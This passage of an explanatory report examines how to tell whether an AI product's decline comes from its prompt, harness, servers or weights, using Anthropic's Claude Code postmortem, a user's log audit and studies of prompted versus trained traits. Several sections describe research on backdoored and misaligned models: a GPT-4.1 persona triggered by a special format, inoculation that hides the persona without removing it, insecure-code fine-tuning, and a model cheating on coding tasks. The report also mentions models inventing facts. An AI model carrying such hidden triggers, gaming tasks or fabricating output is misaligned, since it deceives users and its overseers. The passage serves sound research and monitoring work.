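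The caching bug began on 26 March and affected the same two models. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches the history temporarily so that its servers don't have to process all of it again at every step. A session that had been idle for more than an hour would have lost its cache anyway, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of the bug, the software repeated the deletion on every later turn and kept only the latest block of reasoning, so Claude had less and less record of its reasons as it worked. Each deletion also made the cache useless for the next request, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

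On 16 April Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added length limits to Claude Code's system prompt. The model was to write at most 25 words between tool calls (requests to run a command or read a file, for example) and at most 100 in a final response unless the task needed more. The limits also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic removed them on 20 April.

Each change affected different sessions. To see the effect on an average, suppose that 10% of sessions normally fail. Medium effort raises the failure rate by 3 percentage points in the 80% of sessions that use the default, the caching bug raises it by 20 points in the 15% of sessions that sit idle for an hour, and the length limits raise it by 3 points in all sessions. These percentages are invented for illustration, while the dates come from Anthropic.

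| Dates in 2026 | Active fault | Average failure rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Medium effort | 12.4% |
| 26 March to 7 April | Medium effort and caching bug | 15.4% |
| 7 to 10 April | Caching bug | 13% |
| 10 to 16 April | None of the three | 10% |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limits | 13% |

Users' experiences differed, although the average looks like one broad, uneven decline of a few points. A user who had chosen high effort and always started new sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April, while someone on default effort who returned to old sessions would have seen failures rise from 10% to 13% in early March and then to 33% in late March. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 idle sessions on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. He and a colleague who always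 started new sessions would have disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

Readers can also check the explanation against the schedule. A fault that first appeared on 12 April can't have come from any of the three changes, unless the user was still running a version of Claude Code without the caching fix. Anthropic doesn't report how many complaints fell in that gap.

### The length limits and the 3% drop

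Anthropic had tested the length limits for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, it ran more ablations of the system prompt on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits. Anthropic's disclosure of this one figure is an improvement over xAI's disclosure, which included no figures from its ablations of Grok's instructions in July 2025.

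Opus 4.7 and the length limits both arrived on 16 April, so users who switched models that day couldn't separate the effects of the new weights from those of the new prompt. Anthropic tested the prompt change with both models, which is close to a crossed comparison. The similar drops suggest that the length limits did harm with either set of weights, and that the effect depended little on the model in that evaluation. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 had a rough version of the same test, since their prompt changed and their model didn't.

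But Anthropic doesn't say whether the 3% drop is in percentage points, how many tasks it ran or how the other evaluations came out. With enough evaluations, one score may drop by chance, although a drop in both models makes that less likely. Anthropic also wrote that the limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the same limits might be harmless in another prompt.

A drop this small is easy to miss. If a model solves about 60% of tasks, a tester needs roughly 4,200 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. The caching bug was hard to catch because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Anthropic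 needed more than a week to find the cause.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who found the length instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user improved the output with a script that countered several bad habits, and InfoQ treats this success as validation of Anthropic's diagnosis. The validation is weak because corrective instructions can help regardless of what caused the fault, as with OpenAI's emergency edit against flattery.

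### Laurenzo's audit

The most detailed outside evidence appeared in early April, in a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies the account behind it as Stella Laurenzo's. Claude Code saves a record of every session on the user's computer, so Laurenzo could measure months of behaviour instead of collecting bad examples. The audit covered 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, which contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. benvanik (2026) posted a copy with the same figures, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It describes the logs as the poster's own, so they may largely reflect one engineer's work.

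One of the audit's main measures was how many files Claude read for each edit it made. This ratio fell from 6.6 in the period up to 12 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same time, the share of edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and user interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls. These counts from logs show that Claude Code behaved very differently in these projects in March than in early February.

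The audit's figures don't establish which layer changed. The comparison period includes the launch of Opus 4.6, when many users switched to new weights, and the audit's tables don't separate one model from another. The user's workload also changed, from one to three simultaneous sessions in February to five to ten or more in March, spread over ten projects. The early baseline is also weak. The published percentages imply about 1,200 edits before 13 February, compared with about 15,000 in the March period, and the weekly ratio had already ranged from 21.8 down to 5.2 during the weeks described as good.

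According to InfoQ, the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but the dates don't match as well. The ratio had already fallen to 3.2 by the week of 23 February, about three-quarters of the way from 6.6 to 2.0, before Anthropic changed the effort default. The caching bug began only a week before the end of the audit's data, and the length limits came two weeks after it. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary written before the postmortem, says that Laurenzo's team had been running at maximum effort for some time. If so, the new default wouldn't have applied to them. The postmortem therefore doesn't explain most of the decline in this audit.

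Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, replied to the audit on Hacker News as bcherny and suggested adaptive thinking as another cause. This mode, which became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, lets the model decide how long to reason. A few hours later, Cherny examined five transcripts from another user. All the requests had used high effort, but Claude had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts. Cherny recommended switching adaptive thinking off while the company investigated. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results.

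Adaptive thinking involves both the harness, which switches it on, and the weights, which determine how much the model reasons about a given request. A model that skips reasoning when it shouldn't learned to do so in training, but the behavior appears only when adaptive thinking is on. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so the three causes it lists may not be the only ones.

The audit's counts are stronger than some of its explanations. It links the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users, but its estimates support Cherny's statement that the change affected only the display. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, and where both were visible, the signature's length correlated closely with the reasoning's length (0.971, where 1 is perfect). Judging by the signatures, the typical block had already shrunk by 67% in late February, before the hiding began,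 and its length barely changed afterwards.

The audit also cites a growing gap between the best and worst hours of the day, from a factor of 2.6 to 8.8, as evidence that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to demand. But the best hour contained only 13 blocks, and without the two hours that had 50 blocks or fewer, the later factor is also about 2.6. Opus 4.6 wrote the audit's text, which ends with a request that Anthropic restore the model's ability to think. Anyone with the logs can recount the edits, but the model's explanation for its own decline deserves little weight.

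Other outside measurements also failed to show whether a prompt change or a weight update was responsible. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the security firm Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks with Opus 4.7, 51% with Opus 4.1 and 50% with Sonnet 4.5. These results are nearly the same and come from different models, so they don't show a decline during the spring. Dave Kennedy of the security company TrustedSec reported a 47% fall in code quality, but the article doesn't explain how his team calculated it.

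*The Claude Code Nerf* argued that the weights hadn't changed, partly because Marginlab's daily benchmark of Claude Code still showed normal results in early April. Its conclusion about the product was largely right, but a normal benchmark result can't show where a fault lies. In a January discussion of the benchmark, copied on frontpage, a co-author of the type of test it uses said that it seemed to run just 50 tasks once a day. A 3-point drop would be too small to distinguish from the noise in one day's result. Benchmark tasks also rarely include an hour's pause, so they probably wouldn't have triggered the caching bug.

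### The unaffected API as a comparison group

Anthropic's strongest argument that new weights did not cause the decline is that its API was unaffected. If new weights had caused it, developers who call Opus 4.6 directly should have seen it too, provided that the API and Claude Code used the same weights. The API therefore works as a comparison group for Claude Code.

The comparison should use changes over time, not a single score from each side:

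effect of the product change = (product after − product before) − (API after − API before)

If Claude Code's success rate falls from 60% to 54% while the API's falls from 65% to 64% on the same tasks, the product change accounts for 5 of the 6 points, provided nothing else affected the two routes differently. The two routes needn't start at the same level, and usually won't. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models scored higher in OpenAI's Codex than in a bare command-line harness, by 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for GPT-5. A tester who found Claude Code worse than the API in April, but had no earlier results, would not have known whether it had always been worse.

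Anthropic's statement is the only public evidence that the API was unaffected. Claude Code sends its effort setting to the API with each request. A developer who chose medium effort would presumably have got the same shallower reasoning, so "unaffected" means that Anthropic hadn't changed the setting for developers. Outsiders can therefore reproduce the effort change by sending the same tasks at medium and high effort, and they can test the length limits by adding the published wording to a prompt.

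The tasks also have to match, because some faults in a model may appear only after hours of work in a large codebase, and a developer who sends the API short questions would never see them. The comparison also has to start before the weights change. One that began in March would have missed any effect of the February switch to Opus 4.6, since both the "before" and "after" measurements would have used the new weights.

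The product and the API may also use different models without the user noticing. InfoQ reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code runs some tasks on Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect, and shows this only in detailed logs. Users would then be getting a weaker model for those tasks because the harness chose it, not because Anthropic changed the weights of Opus.

Even a perfect comparison would only show that the weights hadn't changed in a harmful way, and they could still have contributed to the problem. Anthropic wrote the length limits because training had made Opus 4.7 wordy, so a trait in the weights led to a prompt edit that made the code worse.

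The comparison also doesn't show why Anthropic made the changes. Lower effort and shorter histories save computing power, and many users suspected this was the real reason. Anthropic denied intentionally degrading its models. Whatever the reason, the changes were in the product. Users' distrust is understandable, since the company had at first defended the lower effort setting as a response to feedback. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) also points out that the full explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

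### When the API is affected too

A fault that appears in both the product and the API can have a cause other than the weights. Anthropic's official incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the infrastructure bugs of August and September 2025 affected both. The misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests, which peaked at 16% on 31 August, came from neither the prompt nor the weights. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message misrouted.

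Another bug came from a faulty configuration on some of Anthropic's servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might find a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer. A third bug was in the code that selects the most likely tokens. Anthropic had added a workaround for an earlier problem there in December 2024, and removed it in August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the cause. Removing the workaround exposed a deeper error. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as which other operations ran before it.

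In this case, outsiders could compare Claude across providers, because Amazon and Google also sell access to it through Bedrock and Vertex AI. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI, and the stray foreign characters did not appear on either service. If two providers run the same version of a model and it misbehaves through only one, the servers are a more likely cause than the weights.

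The test would have been fairly easy on 31 August and much harder earlier in the month. When the routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, about four in 500 would have been misrouted, and a tester couldn't have told from a slightly worse answer that its request was one of them. Follow-up requests also tended to return to the same server, so a tester working in one long session might have seen faults in almost none of the answers or in almost all of them. Many short sessions from several accounts would have given a better estimate.

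## Experiments that produce the same trait by prompt and by training

Anthropic could compare Claude Code with the API, which helped it argue that Claude's weights were not at fault. Many people who discuss an incident have only the answers that users posted. Researchers can test how much answers alone reveal about the cause by giving one model the same trait once with a prompt and once by training, then comparing the results.

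### A prompt copied into the weights

Askell and colleagues described a technique called context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wrote a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Then they trained a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original did with it. The training minimised this quantity:

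L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model being trained. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

Training a model on a prompt's text has a different effect from prompting it with that text. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't immediately do so, because fine-tuning teaches it what such text looks like without putting the list in its context. Context distillation trains a model to behave as though the prompt were in its context.

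On many but not all of the tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. Both methods also reduced toxicity in larger models by similar amounts. Paid raters who saw answers side by side preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues considered weak evidence that distillation had made the model somewhat worse. A tester would need about 2,200 such comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 53% from an even split.

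A company could therefore move a trait from a model's prompt into its weights without most users noticing. The models were from 2021, but developers still use the idea. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a written character in its system prompt and trained smaller models without that prompt to prefer the teacher's answers to their own.

### The effect of context as a change in weights

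A language model consists of a stack of blocks. In each one, an attention layer brings information from the rest of the input to the token in hand, and a small neural network then transforms the result. Call the token x and the context C. The attention layer's output is A(C, x) with the context and A(x) without it, and W is the network's first matrix of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that, for this token, adding the context has the same effect as leaving it out and changing W by:

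ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Since A(x)ᵀA(x) = ‖A(x)‖², one line is enough to check it:

(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(x) + W (A(C, x) − A(x)) = W A(C, x)

The left side has altered weights and no context, while the right side has the original weights and the context. The rest of the block receives the same numbers either way. ΔW is the smallest change that produces this match, and it has rank one, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row.

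Real blocks also contain connections that carry data past a layer, and these require a second correction, which is a vector. Dherin and colleagues included it when they checked the result in a ten-layer model trained on regression problems, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the basic result to other token positions and later blocks.

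A prompt is equivalent to a different weight change for each token, because the formula for ΔW contains x, whereas training produces one set of weights for all tokens. Suppose that W is the single number 1 and that the context raises every attention output by 1. A token whose attention output without the context, A(x), is 2 needs a ΔW of 0.5, since 1.5 × 2 = 3. A token with A(x) = 4 needs a ΔW of 0.25, since 1.25 × 4 = 5, so no single change to W works for both.

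A single fixed weight update can still approximate a prompt's effect across many inputs. Dherin and colleagues fitted one update to as many as 100 queries in a one-layer model, and with enough queries it also approximated the context's effect on new ones. Context distillation similarly trains one set of weights to imitate a prompt over many inputs. Any difference in output between a prompted trait and a trained one should therefore appear in how the trait varies from input to input, which a single screenshot can't show.

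### Persona vectors

Researchers who have the weights can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in that activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method can extract a persona vector automatically from a plain description of the trait.

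The researchers first write pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and the other for candid ones. They put the same questions to the model under both. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which adapts the method to models without post-training, uses five pairs and 20 questions for each trait, with 20 more questions held back for evaluation. In the version that *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies to 53 traits, the researchers average the activity at a given layer over the tokens of each group of answers and subtract:

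v = mean activity in sycophantic answers − mean activity in candid answers

They can then measure how far any change moves the model along v:

shift = (h_after − h_before) · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the model's average activity on a fixed set of questions. To measure a prompt's effect, a researcher compares h with and without the prompt, using the same weights. The effect of fine-tuning is the change in h when the researcher swaps the weights and keeps the input the same.

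Prompts move models along these persona vectors. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested this using model-written system prompts that expressed a trait at five strengths, with five prompts per strength. Scores along the trait's vector rose roughly in line with the strength, although the relationship was weak for the tendency to hallucinate.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards high or low levels of five standard personality traits, and separately prompted the original model to show the same traits. When the prompted and fine-tuned models answered a personality questionnaire, their internal states had a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer, where 1 means the same direction. This suggests that both methods draw on similar representations of personality in the original model. But the comparison covers the whole internal state, including what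 the models share because they are answering the same question, so the part that expresses the trait may be less similar.

Someone who sees only the model's text has less evidence than these researchers. Even a researcher who found strong activity along the sycophancy direction would know only that the model was being sycophantic. To find the cause, the researcher would still have to remove the prompt or restore the old weights and measure again.

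Researchers who also have the training data can look for the stage of training at which a trait arose. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three families of open models whose developers had released a version from each stage. They extracted a sycophancy direction for each family and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from supervised fine-tuning, not from the later stage that uses people's preferences. On three sycophancy tests, models scored at least 92% as high after supervised fine-tuning as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

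These results are evidence against the common assumption that sycophancy comes mainly from training on human approval. They are consistent with OpenAI's account of April 2025, which concerns a sudden increase between two versions of one model. They may also explain why the March version of GPT-4o was already somewhat flattering, although nobody outside OpenAI can run the same analysis on GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues caution that a dataset's score along the direction doesn't prove that the dataset caused the behaviour.

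### Prompts used during training

A prompt used only during training can affect a model's traits after the prompt is removed. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. They then repeated the training with a system prompt telling the model that it always speaks Spanish. When tested on ordinary questions without that prompt, the second model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals.

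In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish examples included the prompt and the French ones didn't, the model never answered in Spanish.

Tan and colleagues favour the explanation that a prompt asking for a trait makes the trait unsurprising. A model told to answer in Spanish already expects Spanish, so training on Spanish answers would change its general behaviour less. A prompt also has to describe the trait to work. In a test with insecure code, a prompt that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaws gave no protection.

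OpenAI's goblins, by contrast, spread beyond the prompt under which OpenAI had rewarded them. The published parts of that prompt asked for playfulness but not for goblins, so the goblins may have been surprising enough for training to make them a general habit. Nobody has tested this, and a training prompt's influence is hard to predict. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that when models were trained to admit factual errors, a prompt asking for exactly that made them less likely to also admit to hidden objectives. A prompt describing a thoroughly honest persona made them more likely to do so in two of four tasks. Inoculation was also unreliable in reinforcement learning when Zhao and colleagues tried it. With the default prompt, it reduced a small model's rate of cheating on coding tasks from 42% to 23%, but the result varied widely between runs.

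Inoculation can also hide a trait without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on examples that gave it a Hitler persona when a question used a special format. When asked for its name in that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. After inoculation, seven of ten trained models did so at most 1% of the time without a system prompt. When the training prompt was restored, the rate was close to 100%. A prompt with the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

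*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt produced, and this similarity predicts the effect better than similar wording does. An outsider who can see a prompt but not the model's internal states would therefore have trouble guessing which prompts are risky.

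One of these experiments is directly relevant to Grok's outburst of July 2025. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, then tested it under several new system prompts. One of these consisted of two of the three lines that xAI had blamed for the outburst, one about not being afraid to offend and the other about reflecting the tone of a post. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers especially often under this prompt, while the original GPT-4.1 gave none. This supports the idea that the retired instructions could cause the outburst only in combination with a suitable disposition in Grok's weights. The support is limited because the test used a few general questions instead of hostile threads from X and left out the rest of Grok's instructions.

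### Removing or opposing the prompt

A trait can come from training even if it disappears when a tester deletes the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues show this with GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with insecure code. They asked the model questions unrelated to programming, both without a system prompt and with one that only told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

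| GPT-4o's training mix | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, formatting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

A tester who had only the fine-tuned model would see the misaligned answers stop when the formatting prompt was removed. But the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt, so the prompt had this effect only after the weights changed. Deleting a prompt shows whether the current weights need it to produce the trait, but doesn't show whether the prompt or the weights changed.

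The opposite mistake is also possible, because a persona can outlast its system prompt when earlier messages in the conversation still display it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) notes developers' reports of several agent harnesses losing the system prompt when a user resumed a session. A deletion test should therefore start a new conversation with memory switched off.

Users of a consumer product can't delete its prompt, but they can give the model instructions that contradict it. Maiya and colleagues gave three small open models eleven personas, one of them sycophantic, by prompting, training and adjusting the models' internal activity. They then added instructions to stop role-playing and answer naturally. Prompted personas often reverted to a generic helpful assistant, while trained ones were, on average, the most likely to persist.

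*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a model prompted to act paranoid kept interrupting itself with disclaimers about being an AI, while models fine-tuned on paranoid answers gave such answers without disclaimers.

Both signs are somewhat useful for theatrical traits but probably less so for flattery, because flattering doesn't lead a model to add a disclaimer. Developers also train commercial assistants to put the operator's instructions before the user's, so a prompted trait may survive a user's request to drop it. Some models also play prompted personas more coherently than others. A judging model rated the trained personas more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% and 93% of comparisons for two of the three models, but in only 57% for the third.

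The most direct evidence about opposing instructions comes from a crossed comparison by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *More Than Just Style*. They trained four small models towards either "Thinking" or "Feeling", two poles of a popular personality questionnaire, then ran the original and trained versions with prompts for each pole. In one task, the model chose between two machines after seeing one past result from the first and three from the second. The table shows how often Llama 3.2 3B chose the machine with fewer past results.

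| Weights | No personality prompt | Thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Trained towards Feeling | 31.3% | 66.3% |

The same prompt raised the rate by 4.3 points with the original weights and by 35 points with the trained ones. Training lowered the rate by 43 points without the prompt, but by only 12.3 points with it. OpenAI's emergency prompt edit against flattery in April 2025 may likewise have had a large effect only because of the new weights.

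Liu and colleagues made 138 comparisons in which a prompt opposed a trained tendency. The tendency kept its direction in 73.9% of them and reversed in 26.1%. Trained traits are therefore fairly persistent, but a tester who sees a trait reverse under an opposing prompt can't rule out training as its cause. The 73.9% figure also overstates their persistence, because it counts a tendency as retained even if the prompt almost erased it.

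Their questionnaire results also qualify OpenAI's general statement that prompts affect outputs less than post-training does. In all three models they tested both ways, a prompt changed the answers more than training did. In one model, the share of Feeling answers was 63.0% originally, 82.6% after training towards Feeling and 93.5% with a Feeling prompt. More intensive training might have reversed the order, so the comparison depends on how strongly a developer applies each method.

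### Fading in long conversations

A system prompt's influence might fade as the conversation grows, because the prompt stays at the start of the input. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) reports that a small Llama model's attention to its system prompt dropped from one turn to the next. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites the same research as finding significant drift from the instructions within eight rounds. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models prompted with a persona also became more like the same models without one as the dialogue went on.

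Both trained and prompted traits can fade over a long chat, so fading alone doesn't show that a trait came from the prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested models without a system prompt, using 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several subject areas. The models stayed close to their usual assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in those about philosophy or a user's emotional problems.

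Models also drift at different rates, which makes fading an even weaker sign that a trait came from the prompt. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others only after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Restating the instructions restored the assistant's usual manner, so a harness that repeats its prompt could keep a prompted trait steady indefinitely. Fading is probably most useful when the tester knows how quickly the model usually drifts and finds that one new habit fades much faster than the rest of its manner.

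### Spread to other tasks and products

A trait caused by a prompt can appear outside the prompt's subject, so a trait that appears widely did not necessarily come from training. In May 2025, a prompt edit caused Grok to make remarks about South Africa in answers about baseball. A prompt can even bring out behaviour it doesn't mention. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes models whose fine-tuning linked pairs of behaviours. When a system prompt told one such model to prefer owls, the model also gave a linked answer to questions about its favourite tree. Models without the fine-tuning never showed the linked behaviour, so no one could have predicted it from the prompt alone.

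Trained traits vary just as much in how far they spread. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 versions of two small models, covering four behaviours, including sycophancy, and 15 training prompts. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Training was narrower when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. After being trained to mention goblins under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned them in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's default behaviour, the figures were 61% and 4.5%. A tester who found the habit under only one prompt in the model trained with the penalty might easily blame the prompt,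 although training had produced it.

The same training step can produce a habit confined to one prompt or a general one, depending on the model's earlier training. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins under its default prompt, then trained it to do so under a second prompt. The gap in goblin mentions between the second prompt and all the others was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 points without the first round of training.

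The trait's presence in several products is a better sign of a cause in the weights if the products use the same model with different prompts. This is why Arena's observation of GPT-5.5's creature words was useful. But different products' prompts can share a sentence, as ChatGPT's and o3's did with the "vibe" line, so a tester should first check the prompts for shared text.

A trait's absence from one product is weaker evidence of its cause, because the product's prompt may be suppressing the trait. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched Claude models for odd habits left over from training, then repeated the search with Anthropic's published system prompts. The prompts greatly reduced the habits but did not eliminate them. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests. It accepted all of them without a system prompt, but only 26% with a prompt telling it to refuse. Users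 of a product with that prompt would see this severe fault much less often than a developer using the model without it.

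## Outside tests that detect a change or hold one layer fixed

Researchers who train their own models know which layer they changed, but outsiders who study a commercial assistant usually have only the product, an API account and perhaps a copy of the prompt. They can still query a model at regular intervals and record when its output changes, or run one model under several prompts to measure the prompts' effects. Monitoring has to begin before an incident, but outsiders can compare prompts afterwards if the company still serves the relevant weights.

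### The probabilities of a single token

Some APIs return the log probabilities, or logprobs, of the most likely tokens along with the token the model drew. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a probability, so a token with a 50% chance has a logprob of about −0.69. Chauvin and colleagues used logprobs to build a very cheap detector. It sends the model the single letter "x", requests one token and records the available logprobs, usually 5 to 20.

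Identical requests return slightly different logprobs, so a difference between two replies doesn't show that anything has changed. The method therefore collects the same number of replies at two different times, averages each token's logprob within each batch and calculates:

S = (1/n) · Σ_i | mean₁(i) − mean₂(i) |

Here n is the number of different tokens that appear in either batch, and mean₁(i) and mean₂(i) are token i's average logprobs in the two batches. If a reply doesn't list a token, the method assigns it the lowest logprob in that reply, because the true value can't be higher. Suppose only two tokens appear, and one's average goes from −0.5 to −0.8 while the other's goes from −1.2 to −1.0. The absolute differences are 0.3 and 0.2, so S is 0.25.

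A permutation test then checks whether ordinary fluctuation could produce a value that large. It pools the replies from both times, splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates S, repeating the split and calculation many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the observed value. If 4 splits in 1,000 reach 0.25, the p-value is 0.004, and a real change is the better explanation. The test doesn't require the logprobs to follow a bell curve.

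To measure the detector's sensitivity, the team created a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models by fine-tuning, deleting some of the weights or adding random noise. The table compares the detector with two older approaches. AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

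| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Text of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy, since the 95% confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap considerably. The detector could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It had more trouble with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step.

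TinyChange contains only changes to weights, so its results don't measure how well the method detects an edited system prompt. A new prompt would probably shift the logprobs noticeably, because it changes the text the model reads before the letter "x".

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only if S rose far above its usual level for that endpoint and also exceeded 1.0, meaning the listed tokens had become about 2.7 times more or less likely on average. This threshold avoids false alarms but would miss many changes as small as those in TinyChange. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same.

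Nobody confirmed what had happened in any of the 37 cases. The team asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. One flagged change was to Grok 4, sometime between July and October 2025. It may have been the fix that xAI had promised for Grok 4's habit of searching for Musk's opinions, or it may have been new server software.

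Only 23% of the working endpoints the team tried on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned logprobs. Providers can also make the test harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, although its own API still allowed one.

### Inputs with nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that removes the need for logprobs by using only the text the model returns. It relies on inputs for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely.

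Suppose two tokens have nearly the same score and every other token scores much lower. If g is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature, the chance of drawing the first is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

At a tie, g is 0 and p is 50% at any temperature. Suppose a small weight update raises g to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises to 99.995%. A model that used to give each of two answers about half the time now gives the same one almost every time, which a tester would notice after a few tries.

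Most inputs behave in the opposite way. If the first token leads by 2, a low temperature makes the model choose it practically every time, and it will go on doing so when the lead changes to 2.01. The amount of evidence in one reply depends on a signal-to-noise ratio. For two tokens and a small change δ in the gap, the general formula in the paper reduces to:

SNR² = p(1 − p) · δ² / T²

As T falls, 1/T² grows. At a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit. Away from a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero.

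Near-ties are common enough to find by trial and error because computers round numbers and the scores fluctuate between requests, though exact ties should be extremely rare in theory. B3IT sends very short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It then records 50 replies to each chosen input as a reference. For each later check, the team used five inputs and collected three new replies to each.

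On an extended version of TinyChange with nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best other text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67. B3IT still scored 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step.

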